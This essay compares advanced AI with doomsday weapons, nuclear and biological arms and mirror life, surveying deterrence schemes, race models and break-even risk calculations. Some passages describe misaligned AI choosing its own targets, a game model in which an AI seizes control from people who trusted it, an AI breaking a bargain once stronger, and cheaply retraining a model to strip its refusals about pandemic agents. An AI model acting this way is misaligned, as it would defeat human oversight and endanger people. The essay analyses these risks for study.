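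Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful here because both technologies give individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. She says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but they decide whether to release models that other people might later use maliciously to harm that many.

Kahn thought no government would spend billions of dollars to give a few people the power of life and death over everyone. He estimated in 1960 that a doomsday machine would cost $10 billion, or roughly $110 billion today, and large technology companies now spend more than that on data centres every year. They spend it because they expect to make money, so nobody has to approve a budget for a doomsday device. AI companies have less sinister motives than anyone building Kahn's machine would, but his reason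 for thinking no one would build it doesn't apply to them.

Competition makes this worse. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the dangers of an arms race with the uncertainty of a race to invent something. In their model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can even raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

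Private ownership also gives governments a form of control that doomsday accounts often overlook. A government can fine a company, search its offices or order it to stop, but it can't do any of those things to a foreign nuclear power. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast by LaRoche and Panda (2026), makes the related argument that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it. Governments may not use this power, however, especially if they fear that a rival country won't restrain its own companies.

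### Hiroshima and the agreement about danger

After August 1945 nobody could seriously doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and experts still disagree about whether it could. Gunitsky points out in *We're all going to die?* (2026) that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. He thinks people may still estimate a probability, as long as everyone understands that it is a measure of someone's confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

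Some people hope that a limited disaster would produce agreement. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90%, though he says he has no idea how likely extinction is. He cites a Chatham House paper arguing that only a major crisis will get governments to coordinate, but he thinks even this is too optimistic. He argues that an "AI Hiroshima" might not bring people together, because companies would still be competing for profit and the United States and China for power.

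Nuclear history gives him more support than many critics of the analogy allow. Knowing exactly what nuclear weapons could do was not enough to produce rules against their spread, although AI Frontiers attributes those rules to a unique global consensus about the dangers. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Countries did not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, when the two superpowers together had more than 30,000 warheads. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

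AI is less like Kahn's machine because people disagree about how dangerous it is. Kahn stipulated that his machine would kill everyone. A government that would never fund a machine that was certain to cause a catastrophe might still accept what it considers a small chance of one from AI.

Hiroshima showed people what nuclear weapons could do, but nobody would be left to learn from the first use of a real doomsday weapon. If advanced AI is such a weapon, people will have to recognise it from smaller accidents and from reasoning about what a more powerful system could do. The lack of a major AI disaster so far is some evidence about today's systems, but little evidence about much more capable ones.

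### One purpose or many

AI Frontiers says AI is "not a weapon at all". The most important use of nuclear technology has been the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas companies and armies will mostly use AI for ordinary work, such as planning deliveries or maintaining vehicles. For the same reason, most of the scholars in Hatz's review who discuss competition in AI don't call it an arms race, although they accept that countries could have one in military uses of AI.

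Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear boundary between peaceful and military uses, which AI lacks. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, and the United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly that basis. But an AI system that helps chemists design a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

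Some comparisons overstate how clear the boundary is between civilian and military nuclear technology. France reprocesses used reactor fuel commercially, although the same process can supply plutonium for bombs. Enrichment is also a matter of degree. Only 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Many power stations use fuel with about 4%, and a typical bomb needs about 90%. Because most of the effort goes into removing unwanted atoms at the start, a country that has reached 4% has already done about 70% of the work of reaching 90%. Inspectors can still take a sample and measure whether it is enriched to 4% or 90%, but no instrument can measure whether a chemistry model will be used by a hospital or a poisoner.

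One argument in AI Frontiers is less convincing. It compares AI that could help a country obtain weapons of mass destruction to having more people with physics doctorates, which nobody regulates like weapons. But a physicist takes decades to raise and train, may refuse to help, and can work for only one laboratory at a time, while someone with enough computers could run a million copies of a capable model within a week.

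A better argument is that the advantage from AI grows differently. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, and the next thousand bombs matter much less, whereas AI's value rises steadily with its performance. Klyman and Piliero similarly include advantages that don't level off in their list of features unique to AI. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, reaches the gloomy conclusion that stability will come only from control "of the continuum" and not from a balance of power. Britain and France have each settled for a few hundred warheads, but if Moratto is right, no country could ever decide that it had enough AI.

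But AI Frontiers concedes that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI all-or-nothing after all. This matters because the doomsday claim is mainly about superintelligent systems. The gradual view fits the AI that companies sell today much better than it fits a system powerful enough to take over the world.

AI differs from a doomsday weapon most clearly in having many uses. Governments looked for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, and Soviet engineers set off more than a hundred for purposes such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires. The Soviet Union eventually gave up, as the United States had already done with a smaller programme, but nobody expects companies to abandon AI for lack of uses.

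### Waiting for orders

A nuclear warhead doesn't choose a target or decide when to explode, and governments want to keep those decisions with people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. He cites the agreement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached on this in November 2024. By most accounts, even the Soviet Perimeter system left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

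Kahn's machine needed no such officers, and advanced AI resembles it more than it resembles a warhead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 picked targets nobody had assigned. A system that can carry out long plans on its own could begin a catastrophe without anyone ordering it or even knowing it had begun.

The resemblance is only partial, because Kahn's computer followed a simple rule that its owners had written. They knew that five nuclear explosions would set it off and that four would not. The developers of an AI system can't tell from its weights when it would turn on them. In that respect a misaligned AI is worse than the Doomsday Machine, whose owners could at least warn others what to avoid. But an AI system with good values might disobey an owner who ordered it to kill everyone, which Kahn's computer could never have done.

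American nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without the code from using them. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House adviser, who said that countries need to find "the permissive action link for AI" and should want their competitors to have it too. Such a lock could help prevent misuse by keeping a thief from running a stolen model. It would help much less with misalignment, because the dangerous system would be one that its owners had already unlocked and put to work.

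### Biological weapons

Germs have several features that nuclear warheads lack and AI may share. They copy themselves, they can be cheap, the same research produces both cures and weapons, and a contagious germ can kill the people who released it.

A small release of a virus is dangerous because the virus copies itself. If every infected person infects three others and each round takes five days, the virus reaches everyone on Earth in 21 rounds, or 15 weeks, assuming that nobody takes precautions or becomes immune. A real epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. A virus can reproduce in any susceptible body. An AI system could also copy itself, but only onto suitable computers with enough electricity, and people own those computers and can disconnect them.

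Biological weapons have become much cheaper. In 2016, a Canadian team led by David Evans assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. Training a leading AI model costs thousands of times as much. AI is cheap only once somebody else has paid to train the model, because copying it then costs almost nothing.

Biology also has examples of dangerous results that nobody intended. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice reported that they had accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed many vaccinated animals. This is a closer parallel to misalignment than anything in the history of nuclear weapons, because the researchers had a reasonable goal and got something lethal.

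Governments have found biological weapons hard to police, and they may find AI hard to police for much the same reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection agency. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies should have to carry out risk assessments like those for research on the most dangerous germs.

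AI differs from a germ above all in its ability to plan. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to get rid of its rabbits. The virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and by one common estimate it cut the population from 600 million to 100 million in two years. Milder strains then displaced the original because the rabbits they infected lived longer and so spread the virus for longer. The surviving rabbits also evolved some resistance. Unlike the virus, an AI with the goal of killing every rabbit could have noticed that the population was recovering, worked out why and tried something else.

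An AI's ability to plan matters because isolated survivors are the main reason to think a disease would not kill everyone. A virus reaches a remote island only if something carries it there, but an AI could search for the people on it. However, because an AI can plan, people might also be able to bargain with it, deceive it or change its goals, which they can't do with a virus.

### Mirror life

The closest biological counterpart to the doomsday claim is mirror life, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. A mirror bacterium would be made of the same atoms as an ordinary one, but its molecules would fit ordinary molecules poorly, like a left hand in a right-hand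 glove.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They explained that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and few predators could digest them. Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria might still find enough to eat. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

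They proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group thought making one was at least a decade away and would take major technical advances, so scientists could stop before anyone was close.

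This applies the decision reading of "equivalent" to something that isn't a weapon. Scientists wanted to make mirror cells out of curiosity and for possible medical uses, and the argument against making them relies on biological reasoning rather than a past disaster. The 38 scientists argued that a plausible route to mirror bacteria killing everyone was reason enough not to continue, though they did not claim to know it would happen. Someone who accepts their argument can't dismiss the same kind of argument about AI just because no AI has killed millions of people or because its makers mean well.

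The evidence for the two dangers is different, though. The scientists could ask whether particular immune defences would work against a mirror bacterium. The case against advanced AI depends on what goals a future system would have and what its intelligence would let it achieve, and researchers have no science comparable to immunology to help them answer either question.

Giving up mirror life also required little sacrifice. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell, and the group did not propose to stop that work. No company was earning money from mirror bacteria, and no government believed that a rival would dominate the world by making them first. Developers of advanced AI would have to give up much more. The same system that might be dangerous might also do the work of millions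 of researchers, and it is harder to get that benefit from a safer substitute.

Finding a place to stop is easier in biology too, because a mirror cell either can grow and divide or can't. Scientists still disagree about earlier steps, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful in making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. AI has no equally clear threshold. A rule against superintelligence would need a test for when a system is approaching it, and there is no agreed scale for measuring AI's general ability.

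The table compares the main features. The last column assumes an advanced AI system with the power described in premise 2, except in the row on killing nearly everyone, where that power is in dispute.

| Feature | Doomsday Machine | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To deter attack by threatening everyone | To deter or destroy an enemy | To sicken or kill an enemy | Mostly ordinary work |
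| Could kill nearly everyone | Yes, because Kahn stipulated it | Probably not | Possibly, with a new germ | Disputed |
| Hardest part to obtain | Money and a vast excavation | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A suitable germ and the skill to use it | Chips for training, unless someone obtains a copy |
| Makes copies of itself | No | No | Yes | It could, on suitable computers |
| Ease of detection | Its owners would announce it | Fairly easy | Hard | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for copies |
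| Testing the worst case | Impossible | Impossible, though engineers can test single bombs | Impossible | Impossible, though developers can test weaker systems |
| Builders | A government | Governments | Governments, and perhaps small groups | Mostly companies |
| Other uses | None | Power stations, but hardly any for the bomb itself | Vaccines and medical research | Uses across the whole economy |
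| Acts without further orders | Yes, by a fixed rule | No | Yes, after release, but it can't plan | Yes, and it can change its plans |
| Danger to the owner | Death, if it goes off | Retaliation and fallout | Infection | Great if misaligned, much smaller if obedient |

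## Whether anyone could wield it, and whom it would deter

A weapon normally has a user who chooses the target and when to strike. Even Kahn's Doomsday Machine had owners who set the trigger in advance. A state or company might likewise command an obedient advanced AI system, or a small group might use AI to help it cause mass death, but nobody commands a misaligned system.

### When "weapon" is the right word

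An obedient AI system is a general-purpose tool that becomes a weapon when its owner uses it to attack people. It would be more like an army with its own laboratories than a bomb, because it could choose between many kinds of attack and go back to ordinary work afterwards. Its owner would have little reason to kill everyone, since a government that could defeat every rival would gain nothing by wiping out its own population. Such a government might own a system capable of causing doomsday and never want to use it that way.

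When a small group uses AI to make a germ, the germ is the weapon. The AI acts as an expert adviser, and people don't call a chemist a weapon for giving advice to a poisoner. The word "weapon" fits AI better when the AI itself carries out the attack, for example by flying drones.

A misaligned system that picks its own targets is more like an enemy than a weapon. The exception is a system that its owner knows to be misaligned, keeps switched off, and threatens to run. Like Szilard's cobalt bomb, it would be a doomsday weapon in the full sense, although the owner would lose control of it as soon as it started.

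### Kahn's six features

Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six features, and his doomsday machine lacked only one of them, control. AI lacks more than one, and which ones it lacks depends on who is in charge.

| Feature | Obedient system | Small group with a germ that AI helped it make | Misaligned system that nobody commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes, if rivals understand what it can do | Yes | Yes, including to its builders |
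| Inexorable | No, unless the owner gives up the power to call it off | Only after release | Yes, once people can't switch it off |
| Persuasive | Doubtful, because proof may give away the method | Doubtful, because the group may be bluffing | No, because nobody can offer terms |
| Cheap | Expensive to train, cheap to copy | Yes, if somebody else paid for the AI | Expensive to train, cheap to copy |
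| Not prone to accidents | Yes, if it is reliably obedient | No | No, since it is itself an accident |
| Controllable | Yes, by its owner | Not after release | No |

It is harder to make a credible threat with an obedient AI than with nuclear weapons. A country can test a bomb publicly without making its arsenal less effective. But if it shows that its AI has found a way into a rival's military computers, the rival can fix the vulnerability, and if it withholds the evidence, the rival may not believe the threat.

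The owner of an advanced AI can change their mind about retaliating, which is good for humanity but weakens the threat. The owner could fix this by putting the AI in charge of retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help them to cooperate but also to coerce one another. An AI with binding orders to retaliate would do the same job as the computer in Kahn's doomsday machine, and would be open to his same objection that no human would have a chance to intervene.

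### Threats and bargains

A threat works only if the other side believes it and can avoid the harm by behaving. Suppose a country would gain G by crossing a line, and the punishment would cost it C. It expects punishment with probability p if it crosses the line and q if it doesn't. The threat outweighs the gain only if:

(p − q) × C > G

A country might gain 10 by misbehaving and face a punishment that does 100 in harm, with a 30% chance of being punished if it misbehaves and 5% if it behaves. Misbehaving then adds 25 in expected harm, which exceeds the gain, so the country holds back. If the chance of punishment for good behaviour rises to 25%, the added harm falls to 5 and the threat fails, though the punishment is just as severe. If a misaligned AI will attack as soon as it is ready, whatever any government does, misbehaving adds no expected harm, and making the AI more destructive doesn't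 strengthen the deterrent.

The AI might still make a bargain on its own behalf. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either stays peaceful or seizes control. If the AI would gain less from confrontation than from peace, the game can be stable either with both sides leaving each other alone or with both attacking. If it would gain more from confrontation, peace isn't stable, because the AI would seize control from people who trusted it.

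Even if people and an AI both prefer peace, it may not last. Rendall and colleagues point out that people might fear the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to shut it down, so each would have a reason to strike first. Timing also makes a bargain harder, because people have the most leverage while they can still switch the AI off, but an AI that is growing stronger could agree to terms then and break them later.

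A misaligned AI might deter the people thinking of building it, since they can avoid the harm by not building it. But if a rival is going to build the same system anyway, holding back hardly lowers a country's chance of catastrophe, and p and q are again nearly equal.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike costs I to attempt and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and that retaliation would do damage D if it failed. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

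(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If the attempt itself costs almost nothing, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds D, the damage from retaliation. With a 10% chance, the prize must exceed nine times D. The threat of heavier retaliation therefore encourages restraint. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, a country that wins with an aligned system faces no retaliation, because it dominates everyone else. If its system is misaligned, the loser is ruined along with it. Because coming second offers no safety, each country has a reason to hurry.

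Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more hopeful. They argue that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so a country does better if both sides hold back than if it races alone. People who favour racing usually assume that a country does best by racing alone, which would lead each side to race whatever the other does. In the paper's illustration, a country scores 5 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. It should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the one-third is just an example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also studies when a pause would be in a country's own interest, and cites other researchers who see the race as a problem of trust. Governments that don't believe in misalignment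 would have no reason to accept such scores.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a deterrent that could work even on a government that isn't worried about misalignment. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in imitation of the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, even those with nuclear weapons. It might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
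2. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would prepare to sabotage the project before it was finished.
3. They would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities.
4. Each state would expect to lose any project that made a bid for dominance, so it would hold back or agree to inspections.

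MAIM threatens the AI project, not humanity. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, classes most of it as deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Kahn's machine is an extreme case of deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm so great that the act isn't worth it even if it succeeds. Denial is usually more stable and less likely to escalate. MAIM also resembles the kind of deterrent Kahn expected governments to choose, one that is weaker but does less damage if it goes wrong.

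Under MAIM, the AI project is the target of the threat, and the weapons are malware and missiles. But rivals would be treating the project as a weapons programme, whatever its owner's purpose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Critics have objected that nobody knows where the line is that would trigger an attack on a country's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one clear line is a huge fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a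 nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

Their line may come too late. MIRI argues that fully automated research could produce a decisive advantage before a rival noticed and responded, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that this would take months to years. AI now does part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI under human direction, which suggests that developers will approach the line gradually. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making the most advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits or wait longer for them.

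A rival also has to be able to see what a developer is doing. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites, and that even a visible project may not reveal how dangerous its AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that most AI companies have poor security, so spies can get in. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state could not credibly threaten to respond until it knew that a rival had crossed the line, which is what the inspections are meant to show.

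Sabotage might do too little harm to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Unless it fears something worse, it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Sabotage is also often only partly effective. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

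Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. A country that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might choose less provocative methods. That is a good defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it means accepting that failure is not assured. To deter a determined government, rivals would probably have to threaten more than its AI project, so MAIM would depend on punishment after all.

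This makes escalation the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack American data centres if it thought the United States might answer with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better security could increase the danger by blocking cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving only missiles. A country might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to cause nuclear war.

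Finally, governments have to believe in the threat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that each side must take superintelligence seriously and be confident that the other does too. He notes that states rarely carry out preventive strikes, and that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn more, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

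In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, assuming that the United States leads and China makes the threat. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The three estimates are personal judgements, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

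Some researchers at RAND prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack. This approach would not help if the winner's system were misaligned and powerful enough to overcome everyone.

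### Small groups and biological weapons

MAIM is a deterrent for states, which have territory and data centres that a rival can find. A small group may be anonymous, and its members may not mind dying. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated. It first predicted an apocalypse that its members would survive, and its leaders then tried to bring one about, so threatening such people with the end of the world would be pointless.

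The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to use germs failed even though it had money and trained scientists. People who think biological weapons are still out of reach for most groups often cite cases like this. They argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. If they are right, a chatbot that can explain every step still won't turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

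Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work and built a bomb, and they argue that a language model can put into words what someone needs to know to succeed at such a project. They also questioned three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about producing a known virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already help a motivated user develop biological weapons.

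Their evidence is stronger on knowledge than on skill. Accurate instructions don't show that a beginner could follow them, and making an explosive is different from working with a living virus. Yet Aum's failure is less reassuring than it looks, because one reason its anthrax harmed nobody was that the cult had grown a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake that a good adviser might have caught. More capable AI would also be better at working out why an attempt failed, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. It is still unclear how much the need for hands-on skill protects people. The best way to find out would be to watch beginners attempt safe versions of the work with and without AI.

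Even a successful attack would not necessarily cause doomsday. The germ would have to be extremely lethal and reach nearly everyone, and a group with AI advice would be unlikely to manage both on its first attempt. The danger comes partly from the number of possible attackers. If 1,000 groups could each make a devastating weapon, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%. With nine groups, the number of states with nuclear weapons today, it would be under 1%.

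### Nielsen and the obedient system

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that alignment would make AI safe. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not the system escaped their control. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap, easy to make and able to kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet, but a superintelligence might discover in a few years what would have taken people centuries, and it could find such a recipe while doing exactly the science they wanted. Quantum mechanics helped to produce nuclear weapons as well as modern medicine and electronics, and Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the danger.

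Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects other people to undo this training, because armed forces will want systems without such limits and some idealists will object to hiding any truth. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a published model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

This argument distinguishes obedience from safety. A system that does whatever its user asks is as dangerous as its worst user. Refusing to help with mass murder makes a system safer by making it less obedient. Nielsen argues that if some developers build systems that refuse, this won't prevent others from building obedient ones.

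Nielsen thinks alignment research may have increased the risk. Training on human feedback, which began partly as safety research, made chatbots polite enough to become popular products, and their success brought in the money and talent that now drive the AI race. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong. His criticism is fair when applied to methods that mainly make AI easier to sell, but less fair when applied to research that might show a company its system is too dangerous to release.

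His case is weakest in the step from knowledge to a working weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Governments could similarly restrict laboratory equipment and require companies that sell DNA to check what their customers order.

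Nielsen calls this the best reply to his argument, especially since the defenders would have superintelligence too. He answers that institutions need time to adapt and may not get it. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Companies that sell DNA can screen for known dangers before an attack, but an AI might design something that isn't on their lists.

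## What the benefits change

Michael Nielsen fears superintelligence because it would be so good at science, but that ability is also one of the main reasons people want it. Kahn's Doomsday Machine would have given its owners only deterrence, whereas advanced AI might bring new medicines, knowledge and great wealth.

These benefits don't change what happens if things go wrong. A Doomsday Machine that also cured cancer would still kill everyone when it went off, and nobody could stop it. But the benefits do matter to the decision whether to build, because they give people a reason to accept some risk. That also makes it much more likely that somebody will take it.

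### The break-even risk

Suppose building an advanced AI system has a probability p of killing everyone. Let B be the gain if all goes well and L the loss if it doesn't, both compared with not building. On average, building does more good than harm if:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

Solving for p gives the break-even risk, the point above which the gamble is no longer worth taking:

p* = B / (B + L)

The average living person has about 40 years left, so extinction would cost 40 life-years per person. If success would add another 40, B and L are equal and p* is 50%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

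| Assumption | B (life-years per living person) | L (life-years per living person) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success adds 20 years of life | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Success adds 40 years | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Success raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | 1,360 | 40 | 97% |
| Success adds 40 years, and future generations multiply the loss by 1,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 0.1% |
| Success raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, and future generations multiply the loss by 1,000 | 1,360 | 40,000 | 3.3% |
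| Success adds 40 years, and future generations multiply both gain and loss by 1,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 50% |

Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of roughly 10% once people can build such systems and badly want to. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would go ahead on four of these assumptions and refuse on the other two. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about whether to build.

The 0.1% figure depends on both concern for future generations and the option of building AI later. If the choice is between building AI now and never building it, future generations would miss its benefits too, so B grows along with L and the break-even risk returns to 50%. But if people could build a safer system 50 years from now, later generations would lose little from the delay but everything from extinction.

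B and L also depend on the alternatives to advanced AI. Suppose a narrow medical AI that can't make long plans would add 30 of the 40 extra years. The advanced system would then add only 10 more, while extinction would take away 70, and the break-even risk would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using AI as long as:

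yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

At first this gives 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so starting is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because 1% × 10 = 10%.

When society should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this logarithmic utility), society should carry on for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, society might stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6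 is more than 10%.

In Jones's second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. γ measures how fast extra wealth loses its value.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer life justifies much more risk, because it is the same kind of good that extinction takes away. In another of his examples, AI doubles everyone's lifespan, and a society that gives the future full weight should accept a risk of up to 50%, which is the result of the break-even formula when B equals L.

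In the model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 and wealth is infinite, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. The second result depends on the assumption that a society that rejects AI will never find another way to halve the death rate, which is hard to believe over thousands of years.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to know whether people should stop. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover, so their cut-offs would be lower. His models leave out waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

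### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Nick Bostrom, who used the black ball to warn about invention, has now made one of the most detailed arguments for accepting a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

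His figure of 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. On that assumption, building superintelligence immediately gives people alive today more years on average than never building it, provided the risk of extinction is below 97%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best number of years to wait as:

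t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

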